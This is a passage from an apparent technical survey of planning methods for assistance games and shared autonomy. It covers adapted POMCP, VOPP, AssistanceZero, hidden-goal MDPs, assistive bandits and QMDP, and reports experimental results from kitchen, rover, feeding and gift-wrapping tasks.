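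In a kitchen with four recipes and four ingredients, the adapted POMCP needs 4 × 5 = 20 estimates at each human node instead of one for each of 5⁴ = 625 decision rules. The modified Bellman update saves work for the same reason. But exact value iteration fixes the robot's later plan before calculating the human's best action, while the adapted POMCP learns both together.

Malik and colleagues state in Theorem 4 that, with suitable exploration, the estimates converge to the optimal values at the same rate as in POMCP. They argue that the search visits every human action infinitely often, so the estimates of the human's Q-values approach the true values, leaving the robot with an ordinary POMDP.

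The argument has a gap, because trying every action infinitely often doesn't guarantee that the robot's replies and the simulated human's Q-values will improve together. In an ordinary POMDP, the mix of hidden states that reach a node depends only on the history, but in the adapted tree, the mix of goals that reach the node "she made bread" depends on how the simulated human currently chooses. The robot's best reply depends on that mix, and the human's Q-values depend on the robot's reply.

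In the game with two buttons and two objects, suppose the human earns an extra 0.1 for pressing the button of the colour she wants. The players earn 1.1 if the buttons mean their own colours and 1 if they mean the opposite colours. Once the search has mostly simulated the opposite code, a human who tries the other button usually gets the wrong object and earns only 0.1. A robot that changes its reply to one button usually fetches the wrong object too. Both keep experimenting, but less and less often, and they would have to change together to escape the worse code. The proof does not rule out the search staying there. A designer can reduce the risk by running the search several times and keeping the best pair.

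Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by running their tree search, modelled on POMCP, on the coordinator's own POMDP. Each branch records the complete prescriptions, so the belief at a node is fixed and Silver and Veness's convergence theorem applies. But the search has to choose among all the joint prescriptions. In their test, two agents defended a small computer network. Each had two actions and four possible private memories, so there were 2⁴ × 2⁴ = 256 joint prescriptions at every step. The agents performed better as the number of simulations rose.

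### Results in the kitchen and on Mars

Malik and colleagues compared their adaptations with standard PBVI and POMCP on the coordinator POMDP of the kitchen task. They gave both versions of PBVI one hour of computation and both versions of POMCP 30,000 samples, and measured the value each reached:

| Planner and game | Standard | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| PBVI, 3 or 4 ingredients | 0.9025 | 0.9025 |
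| PBVI, 5 ingredients | 0 | 0.9025 |
| PBVI, 4 recipes | 0.451 | 0.679 |
| POMCP, 4 recipes and 4 ingredients | 0.429 ± 0.183 | 0.631 ± 0.221 |

The adapted PBVI also reached 0.9025 with six and seven ingredients. This is the maximum value, since a meal certain to be ready after two steps is worth 0.95² with a discount factor of 0.95. A value of 0.451 corresponds to making two of the four recipes successfully, and 0.679 to making about three.

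These scores don't show which backup Malik and colleagues ran. In their introductory example with two recipes, a robot that ignores the human can reach the maximum score by preparing meat and then bread. The human then adds one unit of bread if she wants a sandwich, or two of tomatoes if she wants soup. So a planner whose robot never responds to her could still get a perfect score in such a game.

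In the POMCP experiment with four recipes, Malik and colleagues also ran FV-POMCP, a tree search designed for teams whose members can observe each other's behaviour. It scored 0.511 ± 0.124, between the other two methods. The ranges overlap considerably, and the paper doesn't define the ± figures, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the PBVI result with five ingredients.

The advantage was clearer in games with more ingredients. With two recipes, standard POMCP did poorly beyond four ingredients, and only the adapted version solved the six- and seven-ingredient games within 30,000 samples. When Malik and colleagues allowed up to 500,000 samples on the six-ingredient game, the adapted version approached the true value faster than the other two methods.

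Another experiment used a modified version of RockSample, a standard POMDP benchmark about a Mars rover. A human steers the rover for part of the day, and it drives itself for the rest. The human knows how much each type of rock is worth, but the rover doesn't. The map is a 5 × 5 grid with four rocks, and each action is a whole path. The rover had five actions when it could move one step per turn and 13 when it could move up to two. With more than one step per turn, both POMCP and FV-POMCP used up 16 GB of memory almost immediately. The adapted POMCP found the optimal policy within two hours when each player had two steps.

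Malik and colleagues solved a game with about 10¹⁰ states, so a large state space need not prevent a solution. But their kitchen experiments involved at most six recipes, and they limited the kitchen task in their study with human participants to two steps. Only POMCP could solve longer versions, and they couldn't be sure that its solutions would be optimal or equally good on every run.

### Other structure that planners can use

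An assistance game hides only θ from the robot, so it is a mixed-observability problem. Malik and colleagues point to a method by Ong and colleagues (2010) that keeps the visible part of the state out of the belief. With 35 kitchen states and ten recipes, a general planner tracks 350 probabilities, while a mixed-observability planner tracks ten and stores a separate set of ten-entry alpha-vectors for each kitchen state.

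SARSOP, a later point-based planner, saves computation by concentrating on beliefs the agent is likely to reach if it acts well. On a version of RockSample with 247,808 states, it scored 21.56 after about 1,000 seconds of planning in advance. Silver and Veness report that POMCP, given some hints about which actions to prefer, scored 20.01 with one second of planning per move and matched SARSOP's score with four seconds per move.

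DESPOT, a sampling planner, draws a limited number of scenarios in advance, each fixing the hidden state and the outcome of every chance event. Its tree branches only on observations that occur in at least one scenario, but it still branches on every action, so on the coordinator POMDP it would face the same difficulty as POMCP. Malik and colleagues expect their idea to carry over easily to SARSOP and DESPOT, but they didn't test either combination.

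### Planners of 2025 and 2026

Newer planners gain speed by running many simulations in parallel. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati, 2025) presents VOPP, which runs entirely on a graphics processor with up to 60,000 simulations at once. Earlier parallel planners lose time because their simulations must keep shared statistics up to date. VOPP's simulations don't have to wait for one another, because it draws each action at random, favouring those that look better so far, and calculates the value of a belief with a formula instead of searching for the best action.

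They tested it on a two-rover form of RockSample, with 200 runs per planner. One version has 20 rocks, 625 joint actions and about 1.7 × 10¹¹ states. With one second per move, the average rewards were:

| Planner | Average reward |
|---|---|
| VOPP | 58.8 |
| HyP-DESPOT, a parallel version of DESPOT | 47.9 |
| DESPOT | 20.9 |
| POMCP | 6.7 |

VOPP scored 50.0 with 0.05 seconds per move. It also handled a version with 50 rocks, 3,025 actions and about 7 × 10²¹ states, on which the other programs crashed. In a navigation task with far fewer actions, it handled 169 × 2¹²⁴ (about 3.6 × 10³⁹) states.

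In a kitchen with four recipes and four ingredients, the coordinator has 3,125 actions. The larger rover problem has almost as many, so VOPP might solve the kitchen game without a modified update. It wouldn't solve much larger games, because it stores a number for every action at every belief in its tree. With ten recipes, the coordinator has about 49 million actions. At four bytes per number, one belief would need 195 MB, and the graphics processor in the experiments had 12 GB.

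*Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a driving planner that runs fast on ordinary processors. It builds search trees 227 to 1,073 times faster than a leading serial planner and can respond to traffic within 14 milliseconds. The planner chooses among nine manoeuvres and assumes that all uncertainty disappears after the first one, so it can search each sampled future separately. In an assistance game, that assumption would remove most of the human's reason to teach the robot.

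Both of these planners need a model of the world. *VOiLA* (Hoerger, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) learns one from simulated data and then plans with VOPP. It trains diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, to predict what happens next and what the robot will observe, then compresses them into smaller networks that produce samples up to nearly 1,000 times faster. On three benchmark problems, VOiLA matched or outperformed leading reinforcement learning methods with less than a tenth of their training data. A four-legged robot using VOiLA completed a search task in all ten runs.

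VOiLA's training data come from a robot that acts at random. This is enough if the environment's response doesn't depend on what the robot plans to do later. In the joint problem, the human's behaviour changes with the robot's plan, so data collected with a random robot wouldn't show how she behaves with one that plans well.

None of these three papers tests its planner on an assistance game, and no one appears to have published a run of any of these planners on the joint problem. VOPP's two rovers share all their information, so their planner chooses a pair of actions rather than a decision rule. VOPP's crowd task is closer to assistance, because the robot must infer from people's movements whether they are curious or shy. But those people follow fixed rules and aren't trying to inform the robot.

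### From ten goals to 10⁴⁰⁰

Laidlaw and colleagues note that most earlier work on assistance games used about ten or fewer reward parameters. Their Minecraft game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goal structures and over 20,000 actions per player, though most actions are invalid at any given moment. Even Malik and colleagues' adapted POMCP couldn't represent this game, because it stores separate estimates for each θ.

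Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, AssistanceZero, uses the structure of the goals instead. A goal assigns one of ten block types to each of 1,100 grid locations, and the reward depends on how many blocks still have to change. A neural network takes the history so far as input and predicts the block type at each location separately. The robot's belief is then 11,000 probabilities instead of a probability for every possible house. The separate predictions leave out some connections between locations, but each prediction depends on everything the human has built so far.

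The same network predicts the human's next action, the value of the current situation and which robot actions are promising. A tree search similar to POMCP uses these predictions to simulate play and choose the robot's actions. Laidlaw and colleagues then train the network to imitate the search's choices and to predict the actual goals, human actions and rewards from these games. They repeat this with new games.

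They tested the robot on 1,000 houses that it had not seen in training, with a simulated human who imitates recorded players:

| Assistant | Share of house completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO is a common reinforcement learning method that learns from rewards without planning ahead. Laidlaw and colleagues think it struggles because it has to learn at the same time to predict the goal and to act on its predictions, from very noisy rewards. AssistanceZero did equally well when they turned off the search during testing and used only the trained network, so the benefit of the search came during training.

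AssistanceZero lacks the guarantees of exact planning because its belief, its values and its model of the human are all learned approximations. It also searches only for a best response to a fixed human policy, so the planner never has to consider decision rules or how the human would adapt to a better robot. The robot can learn to interpret any hints the human model already gives, but the search can't find a better signalling convention for the two players to share.

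## Planning against a fixed model of the human

A designer who needs only the robot's policy can assume a fixed model of how the human behaves and compute a best response to it, as AssistanceZero does. The robot's problem then becomes an assistance POMDP.

### Putting the human into the environment

Suppose the human follows a known policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$. In a standard POMDP, the observation depends on the state that results from an action, but the human's action depends on the state before it. Storing her latest action as part of the new state fixes this. The transition and observation probabilities are then

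$$P(s', a^H, \theta' \mid s, \theta, a^R) = \mathbb{1}[\theta' = \theta]\;\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\;T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R),$$

$$O(o \mid s', a^H, \theta') = \mathbb{1}[\,o = (s', a^H)\,].$$

The robot sees everything except θ. Its reward for an action is the average of $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ over the actions the human might take. If the human's memory affects her behaviour, the state has to include it too.

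Every robot policy produces the same distribution over goals, states and actions in this POMDP as in the original game with this human. It therefore earns the same expected reward in both, so an optimal policy for the POMDP is a best response to $\pi_H$. Laidlaw and colleagues credit this equivalence to a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues.

The planner now chooses only among the robot's own actions. In a kitchen with four recipes and four ingredients, it has five actions to choose from instead of the coordinator's 3,125, and the number stays at five however many recipes there are. Any POMDP solver can handle the problem without changes to its update.

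Updating the value at a single belief also becomes easy, because a fixed human doesn't change her signals when the robot changes its replies. In the six-goal coverage game, the planner can therefore pick the best set for each label separately. But if her modeled code is poor, the robot's best reply may cover only five of the six goals, and the planner can't improve the code because it is fixed.

### Learning without teaching

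The robot can still learn actively. The human in the earlier example picks at random among the kinds of ingredient her recipe lacks. Her next action identifies the recipe for certain half the time if the robot starts with bread, a quarter of the time if it starts with meat, and a sixth of the time if it does nothing. The robot's first move therefore changes how much her behaviour reveals, even though she isn't trying to inform it, and a POMDP planner takes this into account.

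A fixed model of the human does not cover teaching, because the human would have to change her behaviour in response to what the robot can infer. For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the human a player instead of part of the environment. They also observe that many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms amount to tracking the belief a robot needs to choose a best response to some fixed human, usually an expert acting alone or one who makes random errors.

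In the supplies game with three possible preferences, the robot's best response to the expert earns about 71.15, while the optimal pair of human and robot policies earns 72.2. A planner given the optimal human's policy as its model would find the robot policy from that pair and also earn 72.2. So a robot can benefit from teaching in an assistance POMDP, but only if the designer has already included the teaching in the human model.

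According to Emmons and colleagues, Shah and colleagues found that teaching by the human and learning by the assistant both emerge as optimal solutions of the game, without a separate objective for either. When the model of the human is fixed, only the assistant's learning can emerge. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) trained neural networks in a multi-agent setting without giving the assistant demonstrations or an explicit reward function. The trained assistants gathered information and asked questions where appropriate. In a user study, people scored significantly higher with the assistant than without it.

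### Hidden-goal MDPs

Researchers were planning against a fixed model of the human before the term "assistance game" existed. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), Fern, Natarajan and colleagues developed the hidden-goal MDP, which they had first published in 2007. In this model, a human picks one of finitely many goals and then takes turns acting with an assistant. The assistant sees the world and her actions but not her goal, and it may do nothing on its turn. Her policy depends on the current state and her goal, and it need not be optimal.

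If the assistant knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP in which each transition includes the human's next move. A hidden-goal MDP is therefore a collection of MDPs with the same states, one per goal, and the assistant has to work out which one it is in.

The designer rarely knows how a new user behaves, so Fern and colleagues start from a guess and correct it as the user acts. To form the guess, they solve for the value of each action to a person without an assistant, turn these values into Boltzmann probabilities, and treat the probabilities as a set number of imaginary past observations. For example, suppose the guess gives going left a probability of 0.8 and counts as ten observations, eight left and two right. If the user then goes right five times in that situation, the estimate for left falls to 8/15, about 0.53.

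Because the model changes after every episode, Fern and colleagues judged general POMDP solvers too slow. Their assistant updates its belief about the goal and then scores each action by its average value over the possible goals, as QMDP does. They approximated these values either by solving the MDPs in advance for a default user or by using rollouts, which simulate the assistant acting once and the user finishing alone. They could also add a search a few steps ahead, but its computation grows exponentially with depth.

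Twelve computer science graduate students tested the assistants on two tasks. In the doorman task, a person crosses a grid of 49 squares to fetch something and has to open a door before every move, while the assistant tries to open the right door first. In the kitchen task, the person prepares one of eight recipes, and the assistant can fetch, mix and heat ingredients but can't pour them. The table compares the number of actions the students took with the fewest a person would need alone.

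| Task and method | Fewest actions alone | Actions with assistant | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorman, rollouts | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Doorman, solved in advance | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Kitchen, rollouts | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |
| Kitchen, solved in advance | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |

In the doorman task, opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In the kitchen task, the assistant with rollouts helped earlier than the one without, which tended to wait until it was nearly sure of the recipe.

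Searching deeper helped little relative to the extra computation. With simulated users, the deepest search raised the doorman saving from 54% to 62%, but each decision took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03. In the kitchen, the saving stayed at about 64%, although decisions took over 70 times as long. Even the doorman gain may be an overestimate, because the search used the exact policy that the simulated users followed.

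The remaining test used 810 recorded requests to open or save files across 226 folders. The assistant suggests three folders and revises its suggestions if the user ignores them and starts browsing. Simulated users needed an average of 1.23 clicks with the assistant, 1.37 with an earlier prediction system and about 2.6 with the Windows default. Part of the gain came from revising the suggestions, and part from considering folders the user had never opened.

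These results suggest that gathering information often isn't worth much planning effort, because people reveal their goals anyway as they pursue them. But that depends on the task, and Fern and colleagues didn't test an assistant that could ask questions.

### A fixed human can make the worst case harder

Fern and Tadepalli show in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* that solving hidden-goal MDPs is PSPACE-complete, even if the world is deterministic. Solving one here means deciding whether some assistant policy earns at least a given expected reward over a horizon at most proportional to the size of the problem's description.

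The proof resembles the earlier construction for the joint problem, but the human's random actions, rather than coin tosses, set the "for every" variables. Her goal is one clause of the formula, and her actions reveal nothing about which one, so the assistant can guarantee a reward of 1 only if the whole formula is true.

Fixing the human can therefore raise the complexity of planning. In a deterministic world with a known start, the joint problem is in NP because an optimal human does not need to randomise. A fixed human may act randomly, and planning around her is PSPACE-complete in the same kind of world. The planner has far fewer actions to choose from but must prepare for many more ways the interaction could unfold. Fern and Tadepalli call the hard cases pathological because real people's actions usually reveal something about their goals before it is too late to help.

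### Helper actions

The helper-action MDP is a more restricted model in which each human action has a matching helper action, such as opening a door before the person walks through it. For each state and goal, the human regards certain actions as acceptable. If the assistant offers help with one of them, she takes that action and the team receives a reward of 1. Otherwise she picks an action of her own, and the failed offer has no other effect. The doorman and folder tasks fit this model, but the kitchen task doesn't, because the person can't ignore what the assistant has done to the ingredients.

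Some of these problems are still hard:

| Acceptable actions per state and goal | World | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| any number | random | highest expected reward | PSPACE-complete |
| one | random or deterministic | highest expected reward | a simple rule is optimal |
| one | deterministic | fewest rejections in the worst case | solvable in polynomial time |
| at most a constant $k \ge 2$ | deterministic | fewest rejections in the worst case | NP-complete |
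| at most a constant $k \ge 2$ | deterministic | fewest expected rejections | NP-hard |

The simple rule in the second row keeps a list of the goals that are still possible and offers the action that is acceptable for the largest share of them, weighted by their prior probability. It never plans ahead. Even where it isn't optimal, Fern and Tadepalli prove that the expected number of rejected offers is at most the entropy of the prior,

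$$\sum_g P_0(g)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{P_0(g)}.$$

To prove this, suppose the assistant offers action $i$ and the human takes $j$ instead. The rejection rules out every goal for which $i$ was acceptable, and $j$ must be acceptable for every goal that remains. The remaining goals can't have had more total probability than the ones ruled out, because the assistant would then have offered $j$. So each rejection removes at least half of the remaining probability. The true goal is never ruled out, so if its prior probability is 1/8, the assistant can be wrong at most three times, however long the task lasts. Averaging this limit over the goals gives the entropy.

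The rule makes at most three mistakes when there are eight equally likely goals. No assistant can do much better in every problem. If the goals lie at the ends of a path that forks three times, any assistant chooses wrongly at each fork half the time, for an average of 1.5 mistakes. Fern and Tadepalli left open whether the best possible guarantee is closer to 3 mistakes or 1.5.

When the world is deterministic and the human has one acceptable action at each point, the smallest number of mistakes an assistant can guarantee equals the rank of the starting point in the tree formed by the paths to the goals. Each leaf has rank 0. A fork has the highest rank among its branches, plus 1 if at least two branches share that rank. If three rounds of two-way forks split eight goals evenly, the rank is 3. If one goal branches off at a time instead, the rank is 1, because the assistant can always offer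 the main path and the first rejection identifies the goal.

All of these guarantees require a human who recognises good help and accepts it. She doesn't have to teach the assistant, because it can learn from the offers she turns down.

### A human who is still learning

Hidden-goal MDPs and assistance games both assume that the human knows what she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) drops this assumption. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or arms, with different unknown average payouts. In each round the human suggests an arm and the robot decides which one to pull, possibly overruling her. Only the human sees the payout.

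The hidden state now has to include the human's state of knowledge as well as θ, because her suggestions depend on the payouts she has seen. Suppose four arms each pay 0 or 1, and the robot has pulled each arm 12 times. Each arm could have paid out 0 to 12 times, so there are 13⁴ = 28,561 possible records of wins. In the two-recipe kitchen, by contrast, the robot's belief is a single number.

In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan recalls that this growth ruled out the assistance-game solvers of the time, which tracked the belief explicitly. Chan and colleagues instead used PPO to train a recurrent neural network, which can carry information from one step to the next. Chan later ran a standard POMDP solver for hours to confirm that some of the resulting policies were optimal.

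A robot that ignores the human's learning can make her mistakes permanent. If she knows the payouts and only errs at random, a robot that always pulls the arm she has suggested most often will eventually settle on the best one. But if she is still learning and always suggests the arm that looks best so far, a few unlucky payouts from the best arm can lead her to suggest another. The robot then keeps pulling that other arm, and she never sees evidence that would change her mind.

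A better robot explores on the human's behalf. It occasionally pulls every arm, less often as time goes on, and otherwise pulls the arm she has suggested most. The robot never sees a payout, but Chan and colleagues prove that the average loss per round goes to zero if she suggests the arm with the best record more often than any other.

The humans who do best alone aren't always the easiest to help. A human who follows "win-stay, lose-shift" suggests the last arm again if it paid out and a random other arm if it didn't. Alone, she keeps leaving good arms after one bad draw. But when payouts are 0 or 1, the robot can infer from each suggestion exactly what the previous pull paid. It can then run any bandit algorithm, so the pair can do as well as an optimal learner who sees the payouts directly.

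In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, this human and a trained robot earned 3.5 less reward than they would have by always pulling the best arm, while the best unassisted strategy earned 3.2 less. Chan and colleagues tested several human strategies, all of them simple programs, and found that the pair did better when the human's first suggestions revealed more about the best arm. The correlation between this information and the lost reward was −0.82.

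In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan says the point about human learning was new at the time but not very useful, because it is hard to model how people learn. According to the other retrospective, almost nobody in AI safety built on the work.

### Iterated best response

A planner can also use the assistance POMDP to look for a joint solution. The person-by-person approach, also called iterated best response, starts from a guessed human policy and alternates between solving the robot's assistance POMDP and solving the human's own planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their theorem could help justify this method.

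The human's half is much easier than the robot's. She knows θ and can work out the robot's belief from what both have seen, so nothing is hidden from her. For each θ she solves an ordinary MDP whose state is the pair $(s, b)$:

$$V(s, b; \theta) = \max_{a^H} \Big[ R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\; V(s', b'; \theta) \Big],$$

where $a^R = \pi_R(s, b)$ and $b'$ is the belief the robot will form after seeing $a^H$. The robot keeps interpreting her actions through the old human policy during this step, so she can exploit its inferences.

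The robot's next problem is larger because the human's new policy depends on the robot's old belief. An exact planner has to keep that belief as part of the visible state while it tracks a new one, and each further round can add another belief. Keeping only the newest belief saves memory, but the resulting policy may no longer be an exact best response.

No exact step can lower the team's expected reward. In a finite game with a fixed end, the process must stop if players change policy only for a strict gain, but it can stop far below the optimum. Suppose a human wants tea with probability 0.6 and coffee with probability 0.4. She rings a bell once or twice, then the robot brings one of the drinks, and the team gets a reward of 1 if it is the drink she wants. Ringing does not itself affect the reward, so a human who acts as if she were alone has no reason to prefer either signal and picks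 one at random.

The robot's belief that the human wants coffee is then 0.4 whatever it hears, so its best response is always to bring tea. The human can't gain by changing how she rings if the robot always brings tea, so the process stops after one round with an expected reward of 0.6. The coordinator would compare all four of her decision rules and find that the two that use a different signal for each drink give an expected reward of 1.

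A faint hint in the starting model isn't enough to get the players out:

| Chance of two rings if she wants coffee | Chance of two rings if she wants tea | Belief in coffee after two rings | Reward when the process stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| 55% | 45% | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.61 | 1 |

The robot starts to act on the rings only if two rings are more than 1.5 times as likely when the human wants coffee as when the human wants tea, because coffee is the better guess only above that ratio. In the last row, the robot brings coffee after two rings. The human responds by always ringing twice for coffee and once for tea, and the pair reaches the optimum.

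Breaking ties at random would also help here. A human who is indifferent among her four rules has an even chance of picking one that assigns each drink a different number of rings, and the robot would then learn to respond to the rings. But if the second ring takes effort worth 0.01, the tie disappears and she rings once for either drink. The robot never hears two rings, so the model gives it no way to interpret them. If the robot treats two rings as uninformative, it would still bring tea, and neither player has a reason to change.

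This kind of failure is less likely when the process starts from a human whose ordinary behaviour already differs between goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's four imagined players start this way. Such a start doesn't guarantee the optimum, because the process can still get stuck at the expert's policy in the supplies game with three preferences.

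## Planners that assume the goal will soon be known

Once the robot knows the goal, an assistance POMDP becomes an ordinary MDP. QMDP, a planning shortcut from 1995, solves one MDP for each possible goal and averages the results. This treats all uncertainty about the goal as if it will disappear after the robot's next action. QMDP avoids most of the computation in POMDP planning, but a robot that uses it never acts in order to learn.

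### Averaging over goals

Let $Q_\theta(s, a^R)$ be the most the team can expect to earn if the robot takes action $a^R$ in world state $s$ and knows θ from the start, with a human who follows a fixed policy. QMDP scores each action by

$$Q_{\text{QMDP}}(s, b, a^R) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, Q_\theta(s, a^R)$$

and picks the action with the highest score. The robot then updates its belief by Bayes' rule and repeats the calculation.

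In a kitchen with 35 states, four robot actions and ten recipes, the planner stores 1,400 values, and each decision takes 40 multiplications. It never builds conditional plans or searches over beliefs. Each extra recipe adds one more MDP, so the computation grows linearly with the number of recipes.

Hindsight optimisation starts from the same idea. A real robot must choose one policy before it knows the goal, while a hindsight planner chooses the best policy for each goal separately and then averages:

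$$\max_{\pi} \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, V^\pi_\theta(s) \;\le\; \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, \max_{\pi} V^\pi_\theta(s).$$

The left side is the true value and the right side is the hindsight value, which is never lower.

Hindsight planners can also treat chance events this way, by sampling their outcomes in advance and solving each sampled future as if the planner had foreseen it. Suppose a robot bets on a fair coin toss and earns 1 if it is right. Hindsight optimisation values the bet at 1, while QMDP values it at 1/2, because QMDP assumes the planner will know the hidden state but not future tosses. The two methods are equivalent if the goal is the only thing the planner doesn't know. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) uses both names for averaging over goals. Its robot arm moves deterministically, so the names are interchangeable there.

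### Why information has no value

The hindsight value is an average of fixed numbers weighted by the belief, so it is a straight line when plotted against the belief. In the earlier two-step kitchen example, where the human picks at random, the hindsight value is 1 at every belief, while the true value is 1 when the robot is certain of either recipe and 0.75 when the two are equally likely.

If the value is a straight-line function of the belief, learning doesn't change the expected value. Observations move the belief up or down, but the average of the possible new beliefs equals the old one. In that kitchen, the human makes bread with probability 3/4, which raises the belief in the sandwich to 2/3, and otherwise makes tomatoes, which lowers it to 0, so the average is still 1/2. A planner with a straight-line value therefore assigns no benefit to observations, however informative they are.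 The true value curves upwards towards certainty, so the robot gains on average when its belief moves away from the middle.

A small example shows how this can affect a robot's behaviour. A human wants one of two objects, A or B, with equal probability. Fetching an object ends the task and gives a reward of 10 if it is the right one or −10 if it is the wrong one. The robot can also ask her which one she wants, which reveals the goal and gives a reward of −1, or wait, which reveals nothing and gives a reward of −0.5. Rewards are not discounted.

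| Robot's action | If she wants A | If she wants B | QMDP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| fetch A | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| fetch B | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| ask | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| wait | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

A robot that already knew the goal would earn 10 by fetching at once. It would gain nothing by waiting or asking first, and would lose 0.5 or 1 respectively. QMDP therefore chooses to wait. Waiting leaves the belief even, so the scores stay the same and the robot waits forever. Asking once and then fetching would earn 9.

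With a deadline, the robot does eventually act. If it has 20 steps, it waits 19 times and then guesses, for an expected reward of −9.5.

The QMDP robot never asks, because QMDP always scores waiting 0.5 higher than asking. Fetching beats asking once the robot is 95% sure of the goal, but the QMDP robot waits until it is 97.5% sure, which is too cautious. If waiting were impossible, the robot would ask, but QMDP would give the same score of 9 to a question that revealed nothing.

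### A human who reveals her goal anyway

The problem largely disappears if the human shows what she wants while the robot waits. Suppose she takes one step during each wait, and each step independently points to the right object with a fixed probability. QMDP's scores stay the same, but its belief now changes as she moves.

| Chance that a step points to the right object | QMDP's expected reward | Best possible |
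|---|---|---|
| 50% | waits for ever | 9 |
| 80% | 7.27 | 9 |
| 95% | 8.84 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.30 | 9.30 |
| 100% | 9.50 | 9.50 |

At 80%, the robot waits until one object is ahead by three steps, which takes 4.8 waits on average. If it couldn't ask, the best plan would be to fetch at a lead of two, for an expected reward of 7.35. Waiting too long therefore lowers the expected reward by only about 0.08, and most of the loss comes from never asking. At 99%, one step is enough, and even an optimal robot would wait rather than ask.

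This example treats the human as part of the environment. If she also plans with QMDP's assumption, she can lose her reason to help the robot learn. In the earlier game with four objects and two signals that carry no penalty, the players act simultaneously. If both expect the robot to know the object by the next step, every signal looks equally good to the human. If she then picks signals at random, the robot learns nothing and keeps waiting, because fetching now is right only a quarter of the time. They earn nothing, while the optimal pair earns 0.81.

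Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method makes the same assumption but avoids this problem by having the human move first within each step. The robot must respond before it is assumed to learn the goal, so the human still has a reason to signal.

### Sharing control of a robot arm

In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot with a joystick or similar device while a computer adds its own movements. Many such systems predict which object the person wants and help only once confidence in the prediction is high. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell argue that a robot can often help sooner, because some movements are useful for several goals.

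Their system infers the goal from the joystick and uses QMDP to choose how the arm should move. It also assumes the user will stop steering and let the robot finish alone. This assumption gives a simple formula for the value of each goal and makes the method less sensitive to errors in the model of the user. Far from any object, the pull towards each one is proportional to its probability. If two objects lie in opposite directions with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the arm moves towards the more likely one at 40% of full strength. If both lie straight ahead, it moves forward at full strength even if they are equally likely.

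Javdani and colleagues acknowledge that the system never tries to gather information. They accept this because the user is always steering, so the robot learns anyway, and because QMDP is fast enough for continuous movement. They also expect that people would be frustrated by a robot that treated them as a source of answers. A robot arm that gathered information would move to where the user's inputs would differ most between goals, which may not be where the user wants to go.

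Ten people with experience in robotics tested the system by grasping a canteen, a block and a cup. Each person grasped every object once with QMDP and once with a blending system, which adds more help as it becomes more confident about one goal. They were significantly faster with QMDP and used the joysticks less. But when asked which they preferred, they leaned towards the blending system, averaging 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (QMDP), though this wasn't statistically significant. One participant disliked the feeling that the QMDP system had "a mind of its own".

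### Feeding and gift wrapping

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) tested the same approach on a harder task. Participants used a joystick to line up a robot arm's fork with one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so they had to keep switching modes. The analysis covers 22 people, who made five attempts with each of four methods: direct control, blending, QMDP and full autonomy.

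With QMDP, participants speared their chosen bite more often, finished faster and switched modes less than with direct control or blending. They ranked QMDP significantly above blending, but not significantly above direct control. Full autonomy was fastest, but the robot chose the bite, and some participants complained that it chose the wrong one.

QMDP did well here because the hardest part of the task, pointing the fork downwards, was the same for every bite. The robot could turn the fork immediately without knowing which bite the person wanted. The blending system gave no help for the first 29.4 seconds on average, while people using QMDP finished the whole alignment in 18.5 seconds on average. Some of this gap may reflect the design of the blending system. Its confidence depended only on the distance to the nearest target, so it couldn't help from far away however clearly the person steered.

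Sometimes the camera misjudged a bite's position, and the QMDP robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the user tried to correct the motion. The robot's belief covered which bite the user wanted but not errors in the bite's position, so it could not learn of the mistake from the user's steering.

In the third study, a person tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them, and the two had to avoid working on the same box. The QMDP robot moved towards boxes that the person probably wasn't about to use. Javdani and colleagues compared it with a robot that committed to a box once it was at least 50% confident of the person's choice, and with one that stamped the boxes in a fixed random order.

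The QMDP robot's hand never came within 8 cm of the person's, while the hand of the robot that committed was that close 0.44% of the time. People waited an average of 0.46 seconds for the QMDP robot and 1.62 seconds for the fixed-order one. But the whole job took 65.9 seconds with QMDP, compared with 60.6 for the robot that committed and 58.6 for the fixed order, because QMDP kept replanning and moved more slowly. Ratings fell when people saw a collision but otherwise didn't differ significantly between the methods.

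Javdani and colleagues note that the robot couldn't gather information in this task, because its movements had no effect on the person's in their model. QMDP could still wait too long, as in the fetching example, but it had no chance to ask. None of their three studies includes a planner that values information, so the results show the benefit of helping before the goal is certain, but not how much active learning would add.

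### Spoken instructions

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant that infers a human's goal from both her actions and her instructions. CLIPS assumes that the human has made a joint plan for both players, acts on it, and sometimes says part of it aloud. A language model estimates how likely she would be to use those words to describe each possible plan.

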